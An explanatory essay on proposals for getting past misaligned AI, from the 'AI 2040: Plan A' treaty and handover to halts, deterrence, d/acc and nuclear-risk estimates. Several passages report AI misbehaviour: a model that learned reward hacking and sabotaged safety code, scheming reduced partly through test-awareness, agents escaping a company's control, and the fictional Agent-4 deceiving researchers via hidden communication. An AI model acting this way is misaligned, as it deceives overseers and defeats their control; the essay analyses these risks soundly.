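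It is less clear whether the equipment could be ready so soon. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about forty people met to choose which problems to solve, and says that work to build up the field is just beginning. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that a government-led group prototype the technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. A first version could be running in one or two years. But a government would want its best hackers to spend a long time trying to fool the equipment before relying on it for national survival, and they couldn't start until it was built.

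Even perfect equipment only produces evidence, which someone has to interpret. If a data centre uses 3% more electricity than its operator declared, an official has to decide whether this is an accounting error or a hidden training run, and may have reasons to prefer the accounting error. A president who had staked a career on the deal, for example, wouldn't want to announce that China was breaking it. Plan A's best answer to this problem is openness. If companies, scientists and several governments can all see the research, one official can't easily hide a violation. Openness helps less when the evidence comes from secret inspections or intelligence, or when both governments would rather save the deal than expose a violation.

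The same equipment could also let governments watch their own citizens. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if people use AI for nearly everything, whoever can read what goes through the data centres can read nearly everything. *AI 2040: Plan A* would let some systems run without keeping users' data. But according to the essay, it would cap the fully private kind at the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips worldwide, about a millionth of the 100 billion it would allow without such privacy.

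The author who replied said the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. He argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled the best AI. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain why governments would keep the privacy rules. Another commenter noted that the governments able to adopt Plan A could equally adopt it without the privacy rules. The deal gives the United States and China strong reasons to watch each other, but neither has a comparable reason to care whether the other spies on its own people.

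### A limit that rises, and then stops

Once both governments can see most of the world's AI chips, they set a limit on how capable new systems may be, and they raise it together from the early 2030s. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training systems, which people worldwide can use. Other countries accept the rules in return for access, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. They have some influence but not a full vote.

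In AI 2040: Plan A, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 to build AI that keeps learning on the job. This would be very profitable, but such a system could change after passing its pre-release safety tests. Chinese regulators want to allow the method and American regulators want to ban it, so the decision goes to the two countries' leaders. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, and after threats and bargaining, Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

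*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this isn't much of a decision procedure. Countries usually sign agreements to settle in advance how they will handle disputes. A government thinking about joining would want to know what happens between the first complaint and the destruction of its data centres, but the scenario describes only leaders shouting at each other. The essay also argues that there is little reason to expect bargaining between powerful states to produce wise decisions about AI.

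The author who replied said the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly accept a better one. He thought open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the status quo even if governments handled everything else without a plan. Both measures probably would help, because leaders who can see the danger will tend to bargain better. But the scenario needs many such decisions to go well between 2029 and 2040. If there were ten, each with a 95% chance of going well, all ten would go well only about 60% of the time.

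Governments in the scenario also cap economic growth at one doubling a year. Output grows by around 85% a year by 2032–33, and without a cap, growth could start a new arms race. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The American economy would become about nine times larger relative to China's in ten years. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everybody lives well on a citizen's dividend. These figures depend on AI and robots being able to do almost all work, which many economists would dispute. Much slower growth would make the dividend less generous, but it might also make the arms race easier to avoid.

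In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit. By then, the best AI systems are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and there are millions or even billions of these systems.

### Alignment and the handover

The governments use the pause to have these systems work on alignment, even though nobody has yet shown that the systems themselves are trustworthy. AI 2040: Plan A expresses the hope that methods which roughly work on today's systems will roughly work on these too. But the plan doesn't rely on that, and would keep the systems under close guard in data centres until people had better reasons to trust them.

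Researchers would first get whatever useful help they can from systems that might be slightly misaligned, and use it to build systems that do alignment research honestly instead of only appearing to. Those systems would then do the equivalent of tens of billions of years of research. In the best case, people would replace current AI with a more mathematical kind whose alignment they can prove.

The plan depends mostly on the second stage. A flawed proposal from an honest researcher may be easy to correct, but a dishonest researcher could hide the flaw in work that people can't check. If the first systems thought to be trustworthy are not, a billion years of further research from them may make things worse. People could ask separate systems to criticise each other's proposals, though systems trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

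Alexander says "AI 2040: Plan A" allows around ten years for alignment research, though in its story about five are enough. Kokotajlo thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough for human researchers alone, but he finds it plausible that a billion aligned AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people could finish in a few years. Governments can't choose how hard alignment will be, and the scenario assumes it is fairly easy. "Plan A" acknowledges that this assumption might be wrong, and would continue the pause if alignment still isn't solved by 2040.

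Around 2040 in the story, people become very confident that their AI systems are aligned and hand them some powers. Alexander separates government into two layers. Human leaders keep control of policy, which includes almost all day-to-day decisions. The AI systems take over the "sovereignty layer", which includes nuclear weapons. If a president attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, an aligned system would refuse.

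AI 2040: Plan A supports the handover because trustworthy AI could protect the world from people who might break the deal or start a war. If the systems really are aligned, the handover might provide the lasting safeguard that many visions lack. But giving the same power to systems that had only learned to look aligned would be disastrous. A government that can't give orders to its own weapons can't take the power back, so the plan gives up reversibility in exchange for security. Whether that is wise depends almost entirely on how good the evidence of alignment is at the time of the handover.

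The scenario has superintelligence follow soon after, mainly to keep the story moving. Alexander says that if the trusted systems asked for more time, even until 2100, to finish the safety work, people should agree, because most of the reasons for hurrying would be gone.

### Why not go slower?

AI 2040: Plan A argues that delaying the handover has dangers of its own. The largest is that the deal will collapse. Alexander mentions New START and the nuclear agreement with Iran as examples of arms control that didn't last. He thinks the deal would probably fall apart if governments did nothing with it for fifty years, so he wants them to achieve its aims within a decade or two. The second is the covert project, which gets closer to success every year. The third is cheaper technology. If researchers can one day train a dangerous system on a university's computers, governments will have to watch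 far more people or abandon verification. Finally, AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and delay leaves the world exposed to them for longer.

These dangers are why Plan A doesn't simply ask governments to stop. They also make its schedule uncomfortable. If alignment takes thirty years, the pause would have to last well beyond the decade or two that Alexander allows, and beyond the point at which a hidden project could become dangerous. Better detection might help. Some of the people involved expect that by 2040, new tools will make governments very confident that nobody is hiding a project. But those tools don't exist yet, and the plan is more likely to fail if both they and alignment arrive late.

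Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, also object to the plan. Semafor's *View* column reports that they dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. But the team behind the plan puts the chance of extinction at 10% to 30%, so it doesn't think extinction is inevitable either. Alexander's main reply is that even with AI slowed down, his scenario has faster progress than the accelerationists' own. It has growth of up to 100% a year in the 2030s, when they might hope for 10%, and a cure for cancer by 2035, when they might want one by 2050.

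This reply works only if AI is about to become that powerful. Alexander accepts that he is "wrong about everything" if AI brings just a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, but says little of this would matter then. It would still matter somewhat, because governments would have built an enormous inspection system and delayed those inventions for no good reason. Fist, Khan and colleagues take this possibility more seriously in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They aren't sure that slowing AI is worth the drawbacks, so they look for measures that would be useful either way, such as verification technology. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power, whereas under Plan A the United States would let China catch up.

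### What happens if the deal collapses?

A failed deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Kokotajlo explains that governments might stop AI just before an intelligence explosion while companies kept building data centres. If the deal failed a few years later, companies could race again with ten or a hundred times as much compute. The explosion would be faster, leaving people even less time to respond.

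*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each government would be able to destroy the data centres that the other had built since the deal. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each might hold a kill switch for the other's new sites. Or each country could build its new data centres in a country bordering its rival, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A government could then destroy its rival's data centres without killing anyone or attacking the rival's homeland. If this works, both countries would return to roughly the amount of compute they had when they signed the deal.

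Destroying the new data centres would remove much of the extra danger, but not all of it. Companies would still know everything that researchers had published since 2029, and the trained models might survive on chips that the governments didn't destroy. If software had become ten times as efficient, the old chips could do work that once needed ten times as many.

Governments might also destroy compute for bad reasons. In one scenario from the discussion below *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, China becomes less dependent on AI chips than the United States. China could then gain by triggering the mutual destruction of compute, because the United States would lose more. Each government might also worry about an unstable leader on the other side. Nuclear deterrence benefits from radar, which gives a fairly clear signal when missiles are in flight, but the signal of a dangerous AI project might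 come from a panel of experts who disagree.

These problems would make both governments more reluctant to sign. The threat could still deter a secret race, because a government that was caught would lose the data centres it had hoped to race with.

### How likely is success?

AI 2040: Plan A puts the chance that something like its plan happens at 5% to 20%. Rodriguez and Cox report that even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which leaves an 85% chance of avoiding one. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and it succeeds. The estimates are personal judgements, and the result isn't humanity's overall chance of survival, since the world might get past the danger in some other way. Kokotajlo compares the remaining risk to Russian roulette, but he still prefers the plan because he thinks that under current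 conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people.

Most of the doubt is about whether governments would try the plan. The Semafor column compares it to a fairy tale in which leaders suddenly set aside politics, self-interest and greed. A reader commenting below the AI Futures Project's announcement says that by about 2028, politicians would have to believe that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy can't be separated from relations with China. The commenter doubts that a government that believed this would leave the technology with private companies. It might take them over, and the plan would lose its many competing developers.

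Kokotajlo thinks the political will may come from fear. He predicts in tportal's Croatian news report *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'* that an American president will at some point panic about AI, and he hopes that people will already be discussing ideas like Plan A by then. A crisis could well make governments consider things they would refuse today. But a frightened president might prefer something quicker, such as seizing the AI companies, and Chinese leaders would have to want the deal at the same time. In the story, AI advisers with good forecasting records later help voters and politicians choose well, but they could help with the first decision, in 2029, only if people already trusted them by then.

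## What other routes past misaligned AI have been described?

Even Plan A's authors think it is unlikely to be tried. So in most futures, the world either gets past misaligned AI by another route or fails to.

In *What success looks like*, Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues (2022) made an early list of six routes. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or the first powerful system might happen to share its operators' aims. Many overlapping tests and rules might catch every failure. A trading system might crash the world's stock markets and frighten governments into strict regulation. The United States and China might agree to hold AI back, or one state might get far enough ahead to be careful. Hobbhahn and colleagues had doubts about all six. When a reader asked how stable success would be, one of them answered that no realistic scenario felt more stable than the situation with nuclear weapons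 seems today.

Other writers have since developed several of these ideas much further. But Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, points out that nobody has published a scenario for any rival proposal in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Larsen helped write Plan A, so he isn't neutral. Still, the difference in depth makes the proposals harder to compare, because a shorter one may have the same weaknesses without the detail that would reveal them.

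### Muddling through

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that humanity was so likely to fail at alignment that it should aim to "die with dignity". Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disagreed in *Success without dignity* (2023). He gave humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the people most worried about it gain no more influence and discover nothing surprising.

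His story starts with a company that trains a system about as capable as a person. The system has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it already has the concept of doing what a supervisor hopes for. A little further training may be enough to make it act on that concept. If this is cheap, most companies will do it, and well-behaved systems will greatly outnumber misaligned ones. People can then put millions of them to work on alignment, monitoring and computer security. Eventually they might find a cheap method of alignment that works for stronger systems too, or a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act. They might also patch security holes well enough to contain even extremely capable AI.

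Karnofsky expects all this to look like a "dumpster fire" from close up, with companies ignoring good ideas and some safety tests being easy to cheat. But even flawed safety measures may be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The short story *Survival without dignity* is set in a similarly untidy future. A patient asks what has happened to AI in the 21 years since 2024. He learns that "human-level" was never a very useful term, because OpenAI's o1 model could beat scientists at obscure exam questions around the time it stopped losing at tic-tac-toe. If AI abilities keep developing this unevenly, people may have some years with systems that are very useful but can't yet take over.

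One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened since 2023. He noted that the best models learned mostly by predicting text, with only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for good results. He guessed correctly that this would change. Reasoning models such as o1 get far more reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers, which gives them more chances to learn that cheating can be rewarded.

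In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment on the effects of such cheating. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. In one test, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. But most of this wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

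In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to notice when it was being tested, and this accounted for some of the improvement.

Both experiments fit Karnofsky's picture fairly well, because the misbehaviour was real and the remedies took little effort. They are weaker evidence about systems that can hide their goals from researchers, and Karnofsky warned that training a system on its internal states might teach it to obscure them. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a leading company can lose control of what its systems are doing. Karnofsky's picture predicts such failures, so the attack doesn't refute it, but the world's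 survival doesn't confirm it either, since those agents probably couldn't have taken over if they had tried.

Karnofsky's critics worry most that AI systems might go from human level to far beyond it before the well-behaved ones have done much useful work. He replies that automated research might increase the number of AI systems more than the ability of each one, and that even a few months could be enough for a huge workforce. He thinks this objection and two others are each less than 50% likely to be right. But if each had a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others, there would be only a 22% chance that all three were wrong.

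### Spending a lead on safety

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) has two endings that branch from a single decision. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has automated most of its AI research. Its researchers find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is misaligned, while a Chinese rival is only about two months behind. A committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. If they do, its successors eventually kill nearly everybody.

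In the other ending the committee slows down.

1. OpenBrain cuts off a shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 had communicated in a form that people couldn't read. The copies now have to write to one another in English.
2. Outside researchers join the company's small alignment team, question the copies and catch Agent-4 deceiving them.
3. The company shuts Agent-4 down, goes back to an older model and builds new systems that reason in readable English.
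4. The government gives OpenBrain much of the computing power of its American competitors, so that it stays ahead despite the delay.

The AI Futures Project said in 2025 that it wasn't recommending this ending and that the ending made optimistic assumptions about alignment. In particular, a few months of careful work are enough to solve the problem. If solving it took five years, the committee could make the same decision and still lose control of a later system.

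The lead may also be too short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project now expects the winner of the race to have little lead and not to slow down on its own.

Supporters can reply that governments could enlarge the lead by restricting rivals' chips or merging domestic projects, as happens in the story. Safeguards would also be easier to put in place in one project than in several competing ones. But whoever controls that project would have extraordinary power. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a national project of this kind with three other courses and rate its risks of lost control, war and permanent bad government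 as high. They work for MIRI and favour a halt, so they are not neutral. Still, a rival that expects one government to gain control of the world has an obvious reason to stop it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang try to use that reason. They argue that if one state rushes to build superintelligence, it could come to dominate the others, or it could lose control of an AI that then kills their people, so the others would rather sabotage the project early. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

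A government might first spy on a rival's data centres. If it found a dangerous AI project, it could secretly corrupt the training, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres only if everything else failed. Because each side would expect this response, neither would gain much by starting such a project.

Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that deterrence is more realistic than a moratorium, which states would struggle to verify, or an American monopoly, which China would have good reason to sabotage. Deterrence requires no trust. Plan A also includes a threat to data centres, but its purpose is to protect an agreement that both governments have already signed.

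As with Plan A's threat, the warning signs could be hard to interpret. If a rival's largest data centre doubled its electricity use in a month, the company might be serving more customers, or it might be running a million copies of a new AI system to develop its successor. Spies who wait until they are certain may act too late, but acting earlier may start a war over ordinary commercial activity.

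*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. It is probably also temporary, because better chips and algorithms will let smaller and less visible projects do dangerous work. And it could make misalignment worse, because a government that wants AI to police its rivals may train systems that strongly favour its own side and are good at seeking power.

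Barnett and Scher point out that security at AI companies has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for foreign governments to see what is happening and sabotage it. It isn't obvious that such a level of security exists, or that it would stay the same as AI improved both attack and defence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that nuclear deterrence also needed deliberate upkeep. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Governments could similarly make their willingness to sabotage well known, improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need bombs, and keep chips away from extremists. They could also add inspections and shared off-switches. These would help, but with enough of them the arrangement starts to resemble the agreement it was meant to replace. Deterrence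 also only delays superintelligence, so somebody would still have to solve alignment in the meantime.

### A lasting halt

Scher and his colleagues at MIRI have drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. They assume that nobody knows how to align it, that learning how could take decades, and that even a 10% chance of extinction is too high. The United States and China would lead a coalition and try to bring in every other country, because a halt by those two alone would probably last only until the next developer caught up, perhaps in a couple of years.

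The agreement measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs.

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek's R1 model, from early 2025, took about four times as many.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anybody can train a model without permission.

Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at half their rated speed they would need roughly two to four years to reach 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing AI systems, and companies could still develop narrow ones, such as those that drive cars.

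Limits on chips would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. At that pace, after a little over four years, a developer could use an unmonitored training run to reach capabilities that once required an illegal one. Algorithms can also improve in jumps, as they did with the transformer, which was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

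The agreement would therefore restrict research on more capable general AI, as governments already restrict some nuclear and chemical research. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Plan A, by contrast, would make companies publish their methods.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader wants restrictions of this kind, with Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another points out that both governments would then learn about any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it without the other knowing. A ban on publication might keep a dangerous method from the public for years, but it wouldn't by itself stop the two governments best able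 to use it.

The halt also has to last. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years. Scher and his colleagues accept that leaders might come to fear a covert project so much that they would consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They reply that a shorter pause might be too short, and that an agreement designed for decades can still end early. They would lift the halt only after alignment researchers had succeeded for years and agreed on methods that work.

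They call using AI to do the research faster, as in Plan A, an irresponsible gamble, because systems weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem and stronger systems may be misaligned themselves. Plan A's defenders would say that waiting for decades is also a gamble. The choice depends largely on whether people can get honest research out of systems they don't fully trust, which nobody has yet shown at the necessary scale.

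The AI Futures Project lists an indefinite halt, called Plan S, among its alternatives. In the same discussion, one of Plan A's authors says it "might even be better than Plan A". He and a supporter of Plan S disagree partly about how people would use the time. The supporter wants to make humans more intelligent, so that wiser people can decide whether to build superintelligence. The author doubts this could reach most of the population within thirty years, or even sixty, and warns that a few enhanced people might just race faster. He puts as much hope in better public debate, reliable lie detectors, and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe as in enhancement.

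Another participant suggests letting algorithms improve while governments severely restrict the supply of chips, and thinks this might gain 15 to 30 years. This would avoid policing what scientists say to one another, but it would fail sooner if somebody discovered a method that needed few chips.

Surveillance is another worry, because governments would track both chips and researchers. Scher and his colleagues admit that this could help an authoritarian, but they think a company with an aligned superintelligence would be worse, since perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good argument against the present race, but a weaker one against Plan A or slower regulation, which are also meant to prevent such a concentration of power.

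### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that the world needs a rescue of this kind. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and the work inside them. Likewise, before a hospital can hand diagnosis to a new AI system, it has to test the system, train staff, and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

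This slowness gives people time to find out what goes wrong. A system would have to prove reliable in many minor jobs before anyone gave it an important one. If it behaved badly, its owners could restrict its permissions, monitor it more closely or turn it off. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from failures. They oppose keeping AI in the hands of a few trusted companies, because one failure there could affect everyone.

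However, an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals to adopt AI, because it invents the methods, builds the product and can be the first to use it. If AI systems automate its research, the dangerous part of the transition could happen inside that one organisation while others are still revising their procurement rules. This worry is more pressing because METR has measured AI systems completing longer software tasks, and Amodei has warned that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

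Narayanan and Kapoor had largely anticipated this kind of progress. They distinguish a high score on a test from useful work in an organisation, and expect research to face its own delays, such as slow experiments. In a joint article with members of the AI Futures Project in late 2025, they agreed that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

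Longer software tasks are therefore not enough to refute them. Research that kept accelerating after people stopped directing it would be much stronger evidence against them. The joint article also shows that their disagreement with the AI Futures Project is narrower than it first appears, because both groups want governments to be able to see what AI companies are doing.

They disagree more about what to do before anyone knows who is right. A commenter on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten recalls Narayanan and Kapoor arguing that the best preparations for normal AI differ greatly from the best preparations for superintelligence. For example, spreading AI widely helps many institutions adapt to it, but could make a dangerous system impossible to recall. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, suggests testing policies against five futures, from a new AI winter to an intelligence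 explosion. This can identify measures that help in all five, but it can't remove a real conflict between the policies that suit two different futures.

### Better defences and limited tools

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up only some technologies, an idea he called "d/acc". The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" mainly for defensive, decentralised and democratic. For example, air filters and rapid tests would make engineered viruses less deadly, and better software would make computers harder to hack. The world would then be harder for a misaligned system to attack, and no central authority would have to watch everybody.

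Limiting what AI systems can do is a separate idea that often accompanies this one. A tool AI might predict how a protein folds or find an error in a contract, but it wouldn't pursue long-term goals of its own. In 2025 the Foresight Institute published two pathways to 2035, one built around tool AI and the other around d/acc. Both are meant to get most of AI's benefits without a race to AGI.

Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to make than to defend against. Scher and his colleagues add that even where defence wins eventually, attackers may be ahead for a while. For example, an AI system could learn to break into power stations long before engineers secured them all. Superintelligence might also invent weapons nobody had thought to prepare for.

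Buterin replied to this sort of argument when he criticised *AI 2027* in 2025. He thought the scenario let one AI's abilities grow enormously while everybody else's defences stayed much the same. If AI can cure most diseases by 2030, people should also be able to detect and treat new viruses much better than they can today. The criticism is fair, but it assumes that defenders can trust the systems they use. Those defences would be much less useful if a misaligned AI ran the virus detectors.

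In addition to defence, Buterin suggested in 2025 a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, to give people time to prepare. Large AI machines would need new digital signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all of the machines or for none, so that a government couldn't switch off only its rivals' machines.

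Tool AI is also vulnerable to commercial pressure. Customers who like a system that drafts an email will soon want it to send the email, read the reply and arrange the meeting. Companies that refuse to build such agents may lose business to those that do. Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, would therefore put the strictest legal limits on systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A highly capable protein model or a simple household robot would face lighter rules. Governments would still have to decide how much autonomy to allow, and enforce that limit against companies with a strong reason to exceed it.

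### What each route needs

| Route | From technology | From companies | From states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddling through | Human-level systems are cheap to align and don't quickly become far more capable | Ordinary testing and prompt repairs | A strong response once somebody demonstrates the danger |
| Spending a lead | Alignment takes months, with AI's help | A leader that notices misalignment and stops | Protection for the lead, and control over the leader |
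| Deterrence by sabotage | Dangerous projects stay visible and fragile | Security against terrorists and thieves | Clear threats, good intelligence and restraint |
| Lasting halt | Dangerous training keeps needing many chips | An end to frontier training and research | Worldwide enforcement, perhaps for decades |
| AI as normal technology | No intelligence explosion inside a company | Limited permissions and honest reports of failures | Resilient institutions and enough expertise to regulate |
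| Defences and tools | Defence keeps up with attack, and tools are useful without autonomy | Protective products, and no general autonomous agents | Money for defence and limits on autonomy |

Many of these routes can support one another. Karnofsky's muddling through would be more likely to work if the leading company also spent a few months on safety, or if hospitals and power stations were harder to attack. Deterrence could hold off a race while governments negotiated a halt, though Barnett and Scher list how to move from one to the other as a question that needs research. They also argue that governments should build an "off switch", the equipment and legal powers to stop AI development, before they agree on whether to use it. The off switch could also support Buterin's emergency pause. People who expect AI to be a normal technology could accept it as insurance if it were cheap and didn't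 restrict everyday use.

Some of these routes work badly together. Deterrence by sabotage requires each side's data centres to be vulnerable, so excellent cyberdefence would undermine it, just as good missile defences would have undermined nuclear deterrence. A company or country with a large lead is also the obvious target for sabotage, and it may rush if it expects an attack. Buterin's decentralisation and Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for wide access both conflict with a halt that confines chips to monitored buildings and forbids some research.

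The order also matters. A government can begin with light regulation and impose a halt later, provided it has kept track of the chips and nobody has yet trained a system that is dangerous to run. It can't easily impose a halt after a failed race. If a company has already released a dangerous model for anyone to download, a limit on new training would come too late, and inspectors would have to control every computer able to run the model.

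## What must a scenario show about nuclear war?

The world could get past misaligned AI by any of these routes and still have a nuclear war. About 12,000 warheads exist, and none of the routes requires governments to give them up. An author can easily write that there was no nuclear war, because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, which means that a government doesn't attack because the other side would retaliate.

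Deterrence probably does a lot to prevent nuclear war, but it works on leaders who are considering an attack and can see what would follow. It does much less to prevent a war started by a broken sensor, a commander who acts alone, or a president who wrongly believes enemy missiles are on their way. So it may keep the yearly risk low without ever eliminating it.

Robert McNamara, a former American defence secretary, thought that nuclear weapons and human fallibility would sooner or later lead to disaster, but James Schlesinger, who had held the same post, expected the United States to need its deterrent more or less forever. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped to invent public-key cryptography, argues that even a crude estimate of how often deterrence fails could settle whether the risk is acceptable. A failure once in 100 million years on average would be acceptable, but a 1% chance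 each year would mean a 55% chance of failure within eighty years, roughly the lifetime of somebody born today.

### How likely is a nuclear war in any one year?

In *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), Hellman says that a calculation he published in 2008, which multiplied four numbers, was apparently the first quantitative risk analysis of deterrence.

1. Events that could start a crisis like the one over Cuba happen about three times in fifty years, or 6% a year.
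2. One in three of them becomes a major crisis.
3. A major crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading somebody to use a nuclear weapon.
4. That use has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war.

The result is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. Hellman calls this a lower bound because it covers only one way for deterrence to fail. That holds only if the guesses in the last two steps aren't too high, and there have been too few major crises to check them. He has since become more worried. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the situation before Russia invaded Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the situation during the war to playing it every year. With one bullet in six chambers, that means about 1% a year before the invasion and 17% a year since. Even at 17%, the world would have had a better than 40% chance of reaching late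 2026 without a nuclear war, so the fact that none has happened is only weak evidence against his estimate.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) studies one path in more detail, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches a nuclear attack in response. It uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can cause an accident. In the American procedure, a warning from one type of sensor makes duty officers hold a conference. If a second type of sensor confirms the warning, they hold a more serious one, and only a warning that still looks convincing goes to the president. From 1977 to 1983, there were between 43 and 255 conferences of the lowest kind each year, and either none or two of the more serious kind. Across 10,000 runs of the model with different inputs, the median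 risk was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%, but the middle 90% of results ranged from 0.02% to 7%.

Part of this spread comes from how the model handles events that have never happened. No leader has launched missiles because of a false alarm. If five leaders had each faced a convincing one and none had launched, the model's formula would still give the next leader a one in seven chance of launching, on average. This is a standard way to express ignorance, but it produces high numbers when there are few cases. Barrett and his colleagues accept that some of their inputs are probably too high, but they also point out that the model leaves out many ways for a war to start.

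The Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, who typically spent nine hours on the questions. The median expert saw a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%. Few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start. In a 2005 survey, experts' median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none occurred. That estimate may have been too high, although an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen.

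| Estimate | What it counts | Yearly risk | Chance of a century without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war through one kind of crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% | 98% to 61% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | US–Russian war caused by a false alarm | 0.9% | 40% |
| Barrett and colleagues, mean | The same | 2% | 13% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% | 78% |
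| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | about 0.05% | 95% |

By the survival formula, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 37% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 90% if it is 0.1%. We can't tell from history which risk is closer to the truth. From 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, to 2026, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would be 46% at the higher risk and 93% at the lower one, so the record would not be surprising in either case. It would be surprising if the risk had been a steady 7% a year, because the chance of avoiding nuclear war over that period would then be less than 0.5%.

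An author whose story ends in 2045 can say that deterrence held, because even at a risk of 1% a year the world has about an 83% chance of getting that far without nuclear war. But events in the story may change the risk. The median participant in the institute's survey thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. If a Taiwan crisis frightens governments into a treaty on AI, the author can't also assume that the risk stays as low as in a quiet year. A story in which humanity lasts for centuries also has to include something that lowers the annual risk.

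### Would a nuclear war end the story?

A nuclear war that killed ten million people would be one of the worst events in history, but it would kill only about 0.1% of humanity. The experts' 5% chance of such a war by 2045 works out to about 22% over a century. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the same period. If both figures are right, only about one such war in two hundred would permanently destroy humanity's potential.

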